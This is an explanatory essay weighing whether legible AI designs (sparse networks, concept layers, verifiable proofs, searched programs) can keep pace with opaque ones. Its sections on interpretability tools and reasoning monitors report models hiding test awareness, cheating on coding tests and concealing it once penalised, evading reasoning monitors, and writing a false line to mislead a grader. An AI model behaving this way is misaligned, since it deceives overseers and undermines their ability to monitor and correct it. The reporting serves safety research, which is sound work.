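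More compute made networks more or less legible depending on how it was used. Networks with more total parameters but the same number of nonzero ones predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Networks trained on more data also predicted code better, but their circuits were generally larger. The first result is encouraging for legible designs, but the second is a problem because developers improve language models partly by training them on more data.

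The experiments show that sparse models need far more compute than ordinary ones, but not whether the multiple grows with scale, because Gao and colleagues give a range instead of a fitted curve. If the multiple stayed between 100 and 1,000, a sparse model would trail an ordinary one by 13 to 20 years at the halving rate assumed earlier. They also had trouble keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They hope sparse models can reach the level of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, for research purposes. If nobody finds a way to keep larger networks readable, readable networks will also have a higher minimum error than ordinary ones.

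### How much of a sparse network people can read

A circuit shows what some parameters do in one task, but the same parameters may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested parameters one at a time on varied text. They set a parameter to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. They gave those places to a language model, which wrote a short rule describing them, such as "the previous word is a verb of speaking". They then tested the rule on text that the language model hadn't been given.

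Suppose that removing a parameter raises the network's error by 10 units. Restoring the parameter only where the rule applies undoes 8 of them, so its recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply undoes the other 2, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse}) = \min(0.8,\ 0.8) = 0.8$$

A rule passed if it reliably scored at least 0.75 on fresh text and applied to no more than half of all positions. Without that last condition, a rule that always applied would get a perfect score.

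| Network | Nonzero parameters with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network, trained on Python | 15% |
| Drori's sparse network, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network, same architecture and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Drori's two networks give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. The sparse one, from 2026, has a sparse core and a dense output layer, which recovers some of the performance lost with full sparsity.

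Sparsity clearly helps, but by this test 85% of the nonzero parameters in the best network still have no reliable short description. The test is fairly lenient in one respect, since a rule only has to describe when a parameter matters, not what it contributes. But it also rejects any parameter that has two simple roles instead of one.

### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Guide Labs started from an older design called a concept bottleneck. With this design, a program that grades arthritis from X-rays might first estimate named quantities, such as the size of any bone spurs, and then calculate the grade from those quantities alone. A doctor can see which quantities led to the grade and correct any that look wrong.

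To do the same for language, the company needed named concepts for every subject people write about. It used language models to tag documents and merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, then trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages with them. In a small blind test, people rated from 1 to 5 how well a name fitted a group of words. The automatic names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people, so the labels at least make sense to readers.

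Steerling-8B has a transformer of 32 layers, which turns the text so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. An ordinary language model calculates the score of each possible next token directly from *h*. Steerling first splits *h* into three parts:

$$h = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

The named part is a weighted sum of the 33,732 labelled concepts, each with its own list of 4,096 numbers. The unnamed part is a similar sum over 101,196 patterns that the model learns without labels. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, a token's score is exactly the sum of what each concept contributes. If "plaintiff" scores 5.5, for example, 3.0 might come from a concept for civil lawsuits, 0.8 from formal tone, 1.1 from unnamed patterns and 0.6 from the remainder.

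The same structure lets people influence the output by adding a concept's numbers to *h*, which makes the model write about that concept. This worked in the company's tests, but the text was much less fluent than when testers asked for the concept in the prompt.

### Guide Labs' evidence for a small, fixed cost

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described interpretability as a "fixed tax". They trained models of three sizes with and without the concept layer, and accuracy improved almost identically in both versions.

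*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tests this more thoroughly with four families of models. Two of them predict the next token, as most language models do, and two are diffusion models like Steerling, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. One family of each type has the concept layer. The researchers trained models of several sizes at four levels of compute, found the lowest error at each level and fitted a scaling law without a floor:

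$$\text{error} = a \times C^{-b}$$

Here *b* is the rate of improvement, and error is the standard training measure, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability.

| Family | *b* | Fall in error for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | 0.060 | 12.9% |
| Next-token, concept layer | 0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion, ordinary | 0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion, concept layer | 0.072 | 15.3% |

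The paper describes these differences as a small, fixed offset. But they are differences in the rate of improvement, which a fixed multiple of compute would not change. If the table is taken literally, legible models improve faster and will eventually overtake opaque ones.

The researchers don't believe that either. Every model had the same concept library, regardless of size. In the smallest, the concept layer added about 74 million parameters to a transformer of 9 million, and the model was too small to make good use of them. That handicap fades as models grow, which makes the fitted curve steeper than it should be. It also distorts the estimates of the error that would remain with unlimited compute, which came out lower for the legible models in both pairs. The fits therefore can't rule out any of the three forms the penalty could take, although they make a rapidly growing one look unlikely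 over the range tested.

That range is narrow. The paper refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the runs used for the fits go from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 50. The runs for legible and ordinary models overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling took 7.6 × 10²², nearly 250 times as much as the largest of those runs. A curve that allows for a floor predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual error was 2.72. The prediction is good for such a large extrapolation and shows that legible models scale predictably, but it doesn't show that they scale as well as opaque ones.

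### How Steerling compares with other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with other developers' open models of similar size, not with an ordinary version of the same model. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' February release announcement, placed its performance within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. The later paper reports that Steerling's average score is within about 10% of models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

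| Model | Base version, seven tests | Instruction-tuned version, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Average of the other models | 57.8 | 45.4 |

The base version scores about 11% below the average of the others. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the gap is 26%, though some of the tests are different.

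Neither figure measures how much the concept layer lowers performance. Steerling had less compute than the models it is compared with, which counts in its favour, but most of those models date from 2023 and 2024, and Steerling was trained on newer data that the developers chose because it had given strong results. Its training also went wrong in ways that had little to do with legibility. The developers hid too many tokens late in training, after which the model lost about a quarter of its score on a test of general knowledge, and they included too little mathematics and code. They repaired much of the damage by training on a further 150 billion tokens. A second model of the same size, trained in the same way without the concept layer, would show the layer's effect.

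Even that would leave the largest models untested. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 250 times as many as training Steerling took.

### What the concept layer leaves unexplained

The remainder is whatever is left of *h* after subtracting the concepts, so the three parts always add up to the *h* that the transformer produced. The layer therefore mostly itemizes the calculation without restricting it. Training pushes the model somewhat toward using the concepts by randomly dropping parts of the remainder, but the model can still use the remainder for anything the concepts miss.

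The developers tried removing the remainder from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On a four-option multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The paper calls this a "large, persistent capability penalty", and the developers kept the remainder. This is the paper's most informative result on how much legibility reduces performance, because the two models differed only in whether everything had to pass through the concepts. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 article, which reported almost no loss of performance for a design it described as having no remainder.

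In the finished base model, concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. That figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of an answer people can read in words.

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the possibility that training on labelled concepts makes a model look interpretable although the concepts don't affect its decisions. Each concept does add to the score, which answers part of this concern. It is harder to tell whether a concept matches its label. Its strength can be any number between 0 and 1, and the difference between 0.61 and 0.62 could carry information unrelated to its name. The developers call this problem leakage, and for much of training they often replaced the model's own estimates with the correct labels. When they phased this out early in a smaller model, an automatic judge's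 rating of how well the concepts matched their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept it. Steerling's rating is 3.8, which is decent, but some concepts evidently match their names poorly.

All of the authors worked on the model for Guide Labs, which offers it to customers through a product called Clarity, so the company benefits if people believe that legibility is cheap. The paper is more credible because it reports failed experiments, and Guide Labs has released the model for others to test. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige describes running it on a desktop computer, which shows that outsiders can examine the finished model cheaply. Checking the scaling claim would cost much more because it would require training new pairs of models.

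### Why the two results differ

The quotation-mark task shows the difference between the designs. In OpenAI's sparse network, a person can see how the network found the opening mark, recorded its type and used it to choose the closing one. Steerling's concept layer might show that a concept for quoted speech raised the closing mark's score, but not how the model decided between a single and a double mark. That would happen in the 32 transformer layers before the concepts, which are as opaque as those in any other model. Guide Labs also offers tools that estimate which words in the prompt affected an answer and find similar passages in the training data, but neither traces the steps between the prompt and the answer.

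In the terms used earlier, the sparse network makes the procedure and the parts legible for simple tasks, while Steerling makes some of the parts legible at the very end. The cost seems to depend on how much of the computation must be readable. Softmax linear units and a concept layer with a remainder both cost little, but they leave most of the computation opaque. Forcing everything through the concepts cost much more, and making the individual connections readable raised the cost at least a hundredfold. This pattern is only rough, because the teams used different data, sizes and definitions of legibility.

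Other designs may do better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, covers several other ways to build interpretability into a model, including networks with sparse attention. Gao and colleagues hope to combine sparse parameters with a design that uses only part of the network for each token, which might reduce the compute needed and make the network easier to read.

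They also propose using sparse networks to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an already trained dense network, with simple translators between the two at each layer. They changed the sparse network's value for quotation type from double to single and translated the change into the dense network, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. Covering everything a frontier model does would take far too much computation, so they suggest training the sparse counterpart only on narrow behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception.

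## Reading opaque systems and checking what they produce

The prediction covers only the legibility that developers choose through a system's design before training. People can also try to understand an opaque system after it has been trained. They can study its internal activity, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or ask it for something they can check without understanding the system. If any of these works well enough, opaque designs could keep winning and people could still follow much of what matters.

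### Finding features in a trained network

After-the-fact interpretability often starts from the idea that concepts share units (superposition). A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts again. It takes a list of numbers *h* from inside the model, known as activations, and rewrites it as the strengths *f* of a much larger set of features. From those strengths it then tries to rebuild the original list:

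$$f = \max(0,\ W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training adjusts the *W*'s and *b*'s to reduce

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes lost information, and the second penalizes using many features at once. A list of 4,096 numbers might become a million features, with only a hundred or so active at any point in a text. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. There are too many features to name by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a program that has language models write the names and then scores the names. To check that a feature affects behaviour, researchers increase its activation and see how the output changes. When Anthropic did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model began mentioning the bridge in reply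 to almost anything.

The rebuilt list never exactly matches the original. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the rest of a language model has to work from the rebuilt list at a single layer, it usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that such conversions into compute are hard to get right. Still, the estimate is not far from OpenAI's finding that sparse networks needed at least a hundred times the compute. Unlike with sparse networks, developers can run the original model and use the autoencoder only to inspect it, so the errors limit their understanding of the model but don't affect its performance.

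Interpretability methods can also find things that aren't there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found statistically significant "responses" to emotion. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against a stated alternative, as statisticians do.

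### Two laboratories change direction

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings. Google DeepMind's team used to aim for a nearly complete account of them. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. They said they had been disappointed by their own and others' progress toward the more ambitious goal. Most existing methods also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models taking many steps in complicated environments.

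Sparse autoencoders were part of the disappointment. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, judging their progress mostly by how well they rebuilt activations, and later decided that this work had taught it little. It had predicted that a classifier built on readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but Nanda and colleagues report that this mostly didn't happen. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

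Their example of what works better comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract the model's average activations on ordinary texts from its average activations on texts about being tested. This method requires no knowledge of how the network recognizes a test.

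Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". The written announcement is milder, calling near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach but not ruling out that it could be achieved with time and investment. Some readers thought the team was giving up too early. One commenter argued that important discoveries rarely come from asking what will be useful within ten years, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that once researchers judge their work by a performance measure, only work that improves the measure survives, whether or not anybody understands more. That is a fair worry about the field's incentives, but it doesn't show that the older approach was about to succeed.

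Anthropic made a similar change a year later. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had moved from trying to fully explain neural networks towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason was that Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators urgently needed to know why. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

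### Translating activations into English

The main translation method uses two copies of the language model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy to turn a list of activations *h* into a few paragraphs of text, *z*. The other copy has to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards both for reducing

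$$\lVert h - \text{rebuilt}(z) \rVert^2$$

The finished versions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations, which means their squared error is 20–40% of the error from always predicting the average.

This formula doesn't require honest English, so the two copies could in principle end up using a private code. The researchers checked for one by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

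They also tested whether the text describes something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

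The translations are often wrong in detail. For example, a translation might include the false claim that a passage about Korean royal records names a particular king. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. The researchers could directly check only claims about the text in front of the model, so they tested indirectly whether it suspected it was being tested. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

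This legibility is strange because the translator is itself an opaque language model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence. The method is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it that way. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

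### Are networks already readable?

Nick Cammarata thinks the pessimism rests on a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for a famous early case, the image network InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no readable units. In a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes originally introduced to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. He also estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the signals he examined (counting a unit's positive and negative values separately) have one main function, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

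If the image result holds up, it counts against the third premise, because a change made to improve learning also made the network easier to interpret. The language estimate needs more caution. It is hard to reconcile with Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of an ordinary language model, in which few parameters had a reliable rule. But they tested single connections, while Cammarata asks whether the things that activate a unit belong together, which is a lower bar and depends on judgement. He says the percentages change with the threshold for "one thing".

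In the reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. Interpretability is supposed to warn people about behaviour they haven't seen, so its explanations should also hold for gibberish, attempts to trick the model and patterns that exist only in the prompt. A simple test would be whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Even if every unit had a clear name, people might still be unable to follow the whole network, as happened with XCON's readable rules.

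### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Reading a network would be more impressive if it taught people something new. Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero in a study first posted in 2023. They searched its activations for directions that separated the line of play it preferred from a worse line it had considered. Many such directions would be useless or familiar, so they kept only those more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero also had to improve on new positions after training on a few examples of the direction.

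Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again with new positions. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. The test was small, with the lowest gain amounting to one more correct answer out of 16 and the highest to five more out of 12. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as they would from another player's games, rather than from an explanation of the concepts. Still, the result suggests that human experts can learn at least some of the knowledge that an opaque system contains and they lack.

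Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who started much of this research, as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In 2019 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up Olah's hope that understanding trained networks would also change how people make them, so that developers would design models deliberately instead of trying things until something works. On this view, developers understand a model only after training it, but can use what they learn to design the next one. The faulty Russian training data is a small example, since looking inside the model led to a repair. Nobody has yet designed a leading model from an understanding of the previous one's mechanisms.

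According to Hubinger, Olah also guessed that legibility would fall, rise, and then fall again as models improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones use muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. Stronger models should use clearer, more human-like concepts, until they pass human ability and their concepts become alien. Cammarata's results fit the predicted rise, and the grandmasters' modest gains could be an early sign of the second fall, but both are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

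### Reasoning written in words

The most widely used way to inspect language models, reading the reasoning they write out, came from an attempt to improve their performance. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed a large model a few worked examples before each school math problem, which led it to write out intermediate steps before answering. Its score rose from 18% to 57%. Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning, rewarding them mainly for correct answers.

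Writing out reasoning helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token. A model with 32 layers can carry out 32 steps in sequence before it produces a token. If it first writes 500 tokens of reasoning and reads them back, the chain can be up to 16,000 steps long. This is a general method that exploits more computation, as Sutton recommends, and it made part of the procedure readable as a by-product. In that respect, it contradicts the prediction that transparent designs will keep losing.

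People can't treat a model's written reasoning as a full record of what influenced its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, it appeared in the written reasoning only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

But a model can follow a hint without working anything out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued the same year that the reasoning is more revealing when the task is too hard to do without it. They found that models then struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor unless they had substantial help. At OpenAI, researchers found that some of the company's models cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without doing the work. A monitor that read the reasoning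 caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. When the researchers penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. The written reasoning is therefore most useful if developers don't train it to look good.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be getting less useful. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models grow more capable, they can do more tasks without written steps.

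Developers could also let models reason without words. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a list of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 65,536. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, to feed its internal list of numbers straight back in as the next input. On a puzzle that involves searching through possible routes, it got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for a version that reasoned in words, and used far fewer steps. On school mathematics it did worse, scoring 34% against 43% for the version that reasoned in words. Because the model was so small, the results show that wordless reasoning can help, but not that it will do better in large models. If it did, that would be a new case of the prediction coming true, because a readable method would have lost to an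 unreadable one that makes fuller use of the same hardware.

### Proofs that a computer can check

People can also check some of what an opaque system produces without trusting the system. For example, Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program that people can inspect accepts or rejects the whole proof.

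The most striking recent case concerns 3-SAT, a problem in logic. The input is a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", each with at most three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices to try. Better algorithms existed, but they all took exponential time, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis said that this was unavoidable. For some fixed δ greater than zero, every algorithm would need at least

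$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps on the hardest inputs. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, say that hundreds if not thousands of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation found by AI. Anthropic listed Claude as the author of its refutation, and OpenAI released a machine-checked Lean proof along with its paper. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that people must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is much less work than checking the proof, because a person only has to read the definitions and the final claim.

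Computer scientists soon made sense of the proofs and posted simpler ones within days, according to Lance Fortnow's account in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. In a statement reproduced in Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they said that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own, though they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore approaches. Brunner and colleagues showed that an older and weaker hypothesis could take over much of the refuted one's role. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that the result also disproves a related conjecture about satisfying as many conditions as possible, which neither company had mentioned.

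So people came to understand the product and build on it without understanding the networks that made it. This works for a proof because a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, while a forecast of next year's rainfall from the same model would not.

A correct proof can also be less useful than it sounds. The new running time is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks to zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. If we leave out the unknown constant and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.16 when *n* is 2⁶⁰⁰⁰. *Lowered crossover points* estimates that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid would beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe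 (roughly 2²⁶⁶).

### Programs found by search

Program search applies the same idea to code. In FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, a language model writes variations of a short program, another program runs and scores them, and the best ones go into the next prompt. One task was to find large sets of points, with no three on a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. FunSearch found a program that constructs a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496.

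The output was a program a mathematician could read, which helped improve performance. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that one of the programs treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and got a better result. They probably would have missed the pattern in a table of learned parameters.

AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies the method to larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method. It also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. DeepMind said it preferred this rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict.

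This is close to a direct counterexample to the prediction, at least for one job. Search and learning found the winning design, as Sutton would expect, and that design was legible. The opaque model was needed to find the rule but not to run it. The approach requires a program that can score each attempt quickly and accurately, and a good solution short enough to write down. Scheduling meets both conditions, but nobody has found a short program that recognizes leopards.

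Most of the code that language models write never goes through such a process, and a large program can be as hard to survey as XCON was. People can prove that code meets a specification, but this used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying seL4, an operating-system core of under 10,000 lines, took roughly 20 person-years in the 2000s. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team now says language models are making such verification feasible at a much larger scale. If so, opaque systems will make other software easier to trust, a benefit the prediction leaves out.

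### What a correct product leaves unknown

A check on the product establishes only what it tests for. A proof that a program sorts a list correctly doesn't show that the program won't also send a copy of the list to someone else, unless people thought to include that condition.

A correct answer also doesn't show how the system arrived at it. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. Checking the arithmetic would have revealed no problem, but the translated activations and a separate method of tracing causes indicated that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and given the tool's result less weight.

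In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task during training without using macros, which are a way of automating steps in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but the translated activations included a description of it as a way to mislead the grader. Searching the script for macros would have exposed both the violation and the false line, but not whether the model would try something similar on a task that nobody had thought to check.

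## Whether the past record supports a prediction

The fourth premise is that the conditions behind the past defeats will persist. It turns a claim about history into a forecast, so it depends on how much a few past cases can show and on whether computation will keep growing.

### What a few linked cases can show

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far a run of successes should raise our confidence in the next one. Suppose something has happened *s* times in *n* independent trials, and beforehand we thought every possible success rate equally likely. The probability that it happens next time is

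$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Sutton's four cases give 5/6, or 83%. Adding translation, protein structure and hurricane tracks makes seven cases and raises the figure to 89%.

But the formula assumes that the cases are independent and that nobody chose them for their outcome. Sutton chose his for their outcome, and the seven fields have a lot in common. Cheaper computation contributed to every result. Since about 2011, nearly all the winners have used neural networks that learn by gradient descent on graphics chips or similar hardware. Before that, IBM's statistical translation grew out of its work on speech. A stricter count might find three events: deep search in chess, statistical models in speech and translation, and neural networks in almost everything since. For three successes out of three, the formula gives a 20% chance that the next case will be an exception, compared with 11% for seven out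 of seven.

A shared cause can also strengthen a forecast. Someone who knows that a street lies below river level can predict floods without a long record of them. If we understand why the hand-built systems lost, we can ask whether that cause will continue and whether it applies to the next design.

Nielsen objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. The historical cases don't narrow the range much. The best chess programs used hand-written evaluations from the 1950s until about 2020, whereas SIFT, which Lowe introduced in 1999, lost its lead in object recognition in 2012. Because the prediction has no deadline, a legible system that leads today can't count against it, and a company choosing software for the next ten years can't use it.

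Defenders' forecasts have the same problem. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* discusses Sitzmann's forecast that vision systems will stop using explicit camera positions, and concludes that no built-in assumption is safe. It cites generative models that produce realistic video with little built-in geometry. These models are some evidence that the field is moving in that direction, but COLMAP could keep working for decades without refuting the forecast.

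### Legible learned designs have rarely competed

In most of the historical contests, the losing system was both hand-built and partly legible, so the record can't show which trait made it lose. The clearest exceptions are speech recognition in 2011 and machine translation a few years later, when one learned system replaced another that was more legible. But the older systems' legibility was a by-product of design choices made for other reasons. Speech recognition engineers, for example, used bell curves because they were easy to calculate with.

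Machine-learning systems deliberately constrained to be legible have competed mainly on tabular data. There have been few serious attempts to build them for language, and the largest, Steerling-8B, used a small fraction of the compute used for GPT-4.

A few failures are weak evidence that something is impossible. Suppose we give even odds that a legible learned design can match opaque ones, and think that if it can, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding. After three failures, the probability that it is possible falls from 50% to

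$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5} \approx 34\%$$

After 30 failures it would be about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the record in language has much closer to three attempts than 30, and not all of them clearly failed.

A defender of the prediction can reply that the lack of attempts is also evidence. People have worried about opaque networks for years, and if legible ones worked as well, someone would probably have built them. This argument has some force, but Guide Labs needed language models to label billions of passages with concepts, and nobody could have done that cheaply when Sutton wrote his essay. The absence of such designs before then is therefore weak evidence about how well they can work now.

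### Brooks on where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning still relies on human ingenuity but moves it to tasks such as network design and data labelling. He thought a fair comparison would count the total cost of a solution, including this human work and the electricity.

He is right that the work moved, but the human work that survived is mostly the kind whose benefits grow with computation, which is what Sutton would expect. A hand-written rule improves how a system handles one kind of case, while a better training method improves how it handles every case, including cases in other fields.

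Several of Brooks's more specific claims are now easier to judge.

| Brooks's claim in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making networks learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would raise computing costs by many orders of magnitude | Wrong. Vision transformers mostly learn this, and with enough data they beat convolutional networks using less compute |
| Large computing budgets would put leading research beyond individuals and even large university departments | Right |
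| That was not a sustainable way to make further progress | Wrong so far |
| Each new machine learning problem would need new special-purpose hardware | Wrong. The same kinds of chips train networks for text, images and proteins |
| Power consumption would make learned systems impractical, for example in self-driving cars | Wrong for cars, given Waymo's 270 million driverless miles |
| People need far fewer examples than networks do | Still true of training, though a trained language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt |

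A commenter on Brooks's essay suggested a useful test for built-in knowledge: whether it rules out wrong solutions without also ruling out right ones. Convolution passed this test for a long time. The same test applies to legibility. Requiring a bank's program to keep its accounts balanced passes, because it excludes only errors. The requirement that a chess evaluation use named concepts failed because it excluded better evaluations.

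### Welling on scarce data

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected that Sutton had left out data. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes him as saying that the field's most fundamental lesson is the bias–variance trade-off. For predictions of a quantity, the average squared error has three sources:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

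Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they change from one set of training data to another. Suppose a program has to predict the path of a ball from five inaccurate measurements. If its programmers tell it to assume a parabola, it has only three numbers to estimate and will do fairly well. A method that can fit any curve will follow the measurement errors and do badly. With 5,000 measurements, the flexible method can learn the shape of the path from the data, including the effect of air resistance, which the parabola leaves out.

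Welling thought people need to build in less knowledge when data are plentiful and more when they are scarce. He gave self-driving cars as a case where computation alone wouldn't solve most problems, and expected general AI to need explicit models of the world.

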